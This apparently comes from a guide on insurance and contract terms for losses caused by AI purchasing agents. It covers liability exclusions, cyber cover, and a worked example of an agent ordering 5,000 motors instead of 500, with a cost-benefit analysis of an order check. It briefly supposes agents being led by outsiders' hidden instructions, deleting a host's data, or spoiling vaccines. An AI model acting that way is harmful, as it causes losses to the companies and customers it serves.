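The general liability exclusions come from ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. If an agent spoils a customer's vaccines by changing the temperature of a cold store, such an exclusion could leave the company that runs the agent uninsured for the loss. The exclusion matters little if the agent orders too many bearings, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses.

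Cyber insurance is uncertain for a different reason. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In its prompt injection example, cover may depend on whether the attack counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". An insurer could argue that an agent using its own valid key had authorised access. Reuters reports in *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, and that insurers are considering whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

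Some insurers do offer explicit cover for AI. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies for problems such as AI that performs badly or produces false information, according to Reuters. AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard and an independent audit, and charges less for safer systems, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million, wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

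The CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million. That is ample for most purchasing mistakes but not for an agent that damages thousands of companies. Leung and colleagues also warn that they measured what insurers publicly claim to cover, not what insurers would pay, so a product page that mentions "AI errors" does not prove that the policy covers a wrong order.

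A company should send its insurer three short scenarios: one in which its agent orders too much, one in which it deletes a host's data, and one in which it follows an outsider's hidden instructions. It should ask for written answers on whether the policy would pay in each case and how much of the loss the company would have to bear first. It should also show the insurer any indemnity it plans to sign, because liability policies often exclude liability that a company has only because it agreed to it in a contract.

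Insurers need good logs too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that an insurer can't apply an exclusion for losses caused by a faulty underlying model if it can't trace an error to its source. The paper also recommends making payouts conditional on good safety practices. A manufacturer with such a policy could lose its cover by switching off its logs to save storage costs.

The host may ask the deploying company to carry a stated amount of insurance. A small company may reasonably object if the premium exceeds what it earns from the relationship. The clause should name the kind of loss covered, the minimum amount and the highest acceptable deductible, and require the deploying company to notify the host if the insurer adds an AI exclusion. Requiring only "adequate insurance" leaves these terms undefined, and a certificate for a general liability policy may lead the host to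 assume coverage that doesn't exist.

### One wrong order under three agreements

The following figures are invented. The pump manufacturer needs 500 electric motors at $80 each, a total of $40,000. Its agent orders 5,000, for $400,000. The supplier ships them all before anyone notices, and the manufacturer keeps 500 and sends back the rest.

The supplier resells the 4,500 unwanted motors for $56 each. It loses $24 on each motor, or $108,000, and spends $12,000 on freight. The total loss is $120,000.

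| What the contracts provide | Supplier bears | Manufacturer bears | Agent provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order with a valid key binds the manufacturer | $0 | $120,000 | $0 |
| The supplier must check unusual quantities, and it failed to do so | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Every order binds the manufacturer, but the provider indemnifies it up to $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Under **strict attribution**, the manufacturer owes the supplier the full $120,000. The supplier should keep the freight bills and proof of the resale price, because the manufacturer may argue that the supplier could have sold the motors for more.

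**An agreed quantity check.** Suppose the supplier had promised to hold any order above 1,500 motors until a named buyer confirmed it, but its staff had switched the check off during a busy week. Under the clause, the manufacturer pays for only the 500 motors it needed. The supplier bears the whole loss, even though the manufacturer's agent made the original mistake, because the supplier had agreed to a simple check that would have prevented the loss.

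If the agent provider's indemnity is capped at 12 months' fees and the manufacturer has paid $5,000 a month for a full year, the manufacturer pays the supplier $120,000 and recovers $60,000 from the provider. If it had been a customer for only three months, it might recover just $15,000. It would recover nothing if the indemnity covered only intellectual-property claims, and it would still have to pay the supplier if the provider went bankrupt.

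Insurance might not help much either. Even a policy that covered this kind of mistake would pay only $20,000 of a $120,000 loss if it had a $100,000 deductible.

### Is the check worth its cost?

Suppose the manufacturer places 40,000 orders a year and its agent typically makes one such error a year. A check costs $0.50 per order and catches 80 percent of these errors.

| | Without the check | With the check |
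|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $0 | $20,000 |
| Average yearly loss from errors | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $44,000 |

The check prevents $96,000 of losses in an average year, so it saves $76,000 after its own cost. It would still break even if such an error happened only once every 4.8 years.

Under strict attribution, the supplier never bears the loss, so it has no financial reason to spend $20,000 on the check to prevent it. The manufacturer should offer to pay the 50 cents. If the provider has promised a $60,000 indemnity, the check saves the manufacturer and the provider an average of $48,000 a year each, so the manufacturer can reasonably ask the provider to share the cost.

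The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the check also stops 400 correct orders a year and a buyer takes 15 minutes to confirm each one, that adds 100 hours of work. At $40 an hour, this work costs $4,000 and reduces the saving to $72,000. Delays could cost more if a production line is waiting for the parts.

The 80 percent figure may not apply to every kind of mistake. If the usual order is 500 motors, a mistaken order for 5,000 is easy to spot, but one for 700 looks normal. The parties should test the check with a mix of correct and deliberately wrong orders, including some only slightly too large.

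They could also save money by having a person review only orders more than three times the normal size. If 2 percent of the 40,000 orders are that large, the 800 reviews would cost $8,000 a year at $10 each. This check would miss the order for 700 motors, but that mistake costs far less than the one for 5,000.
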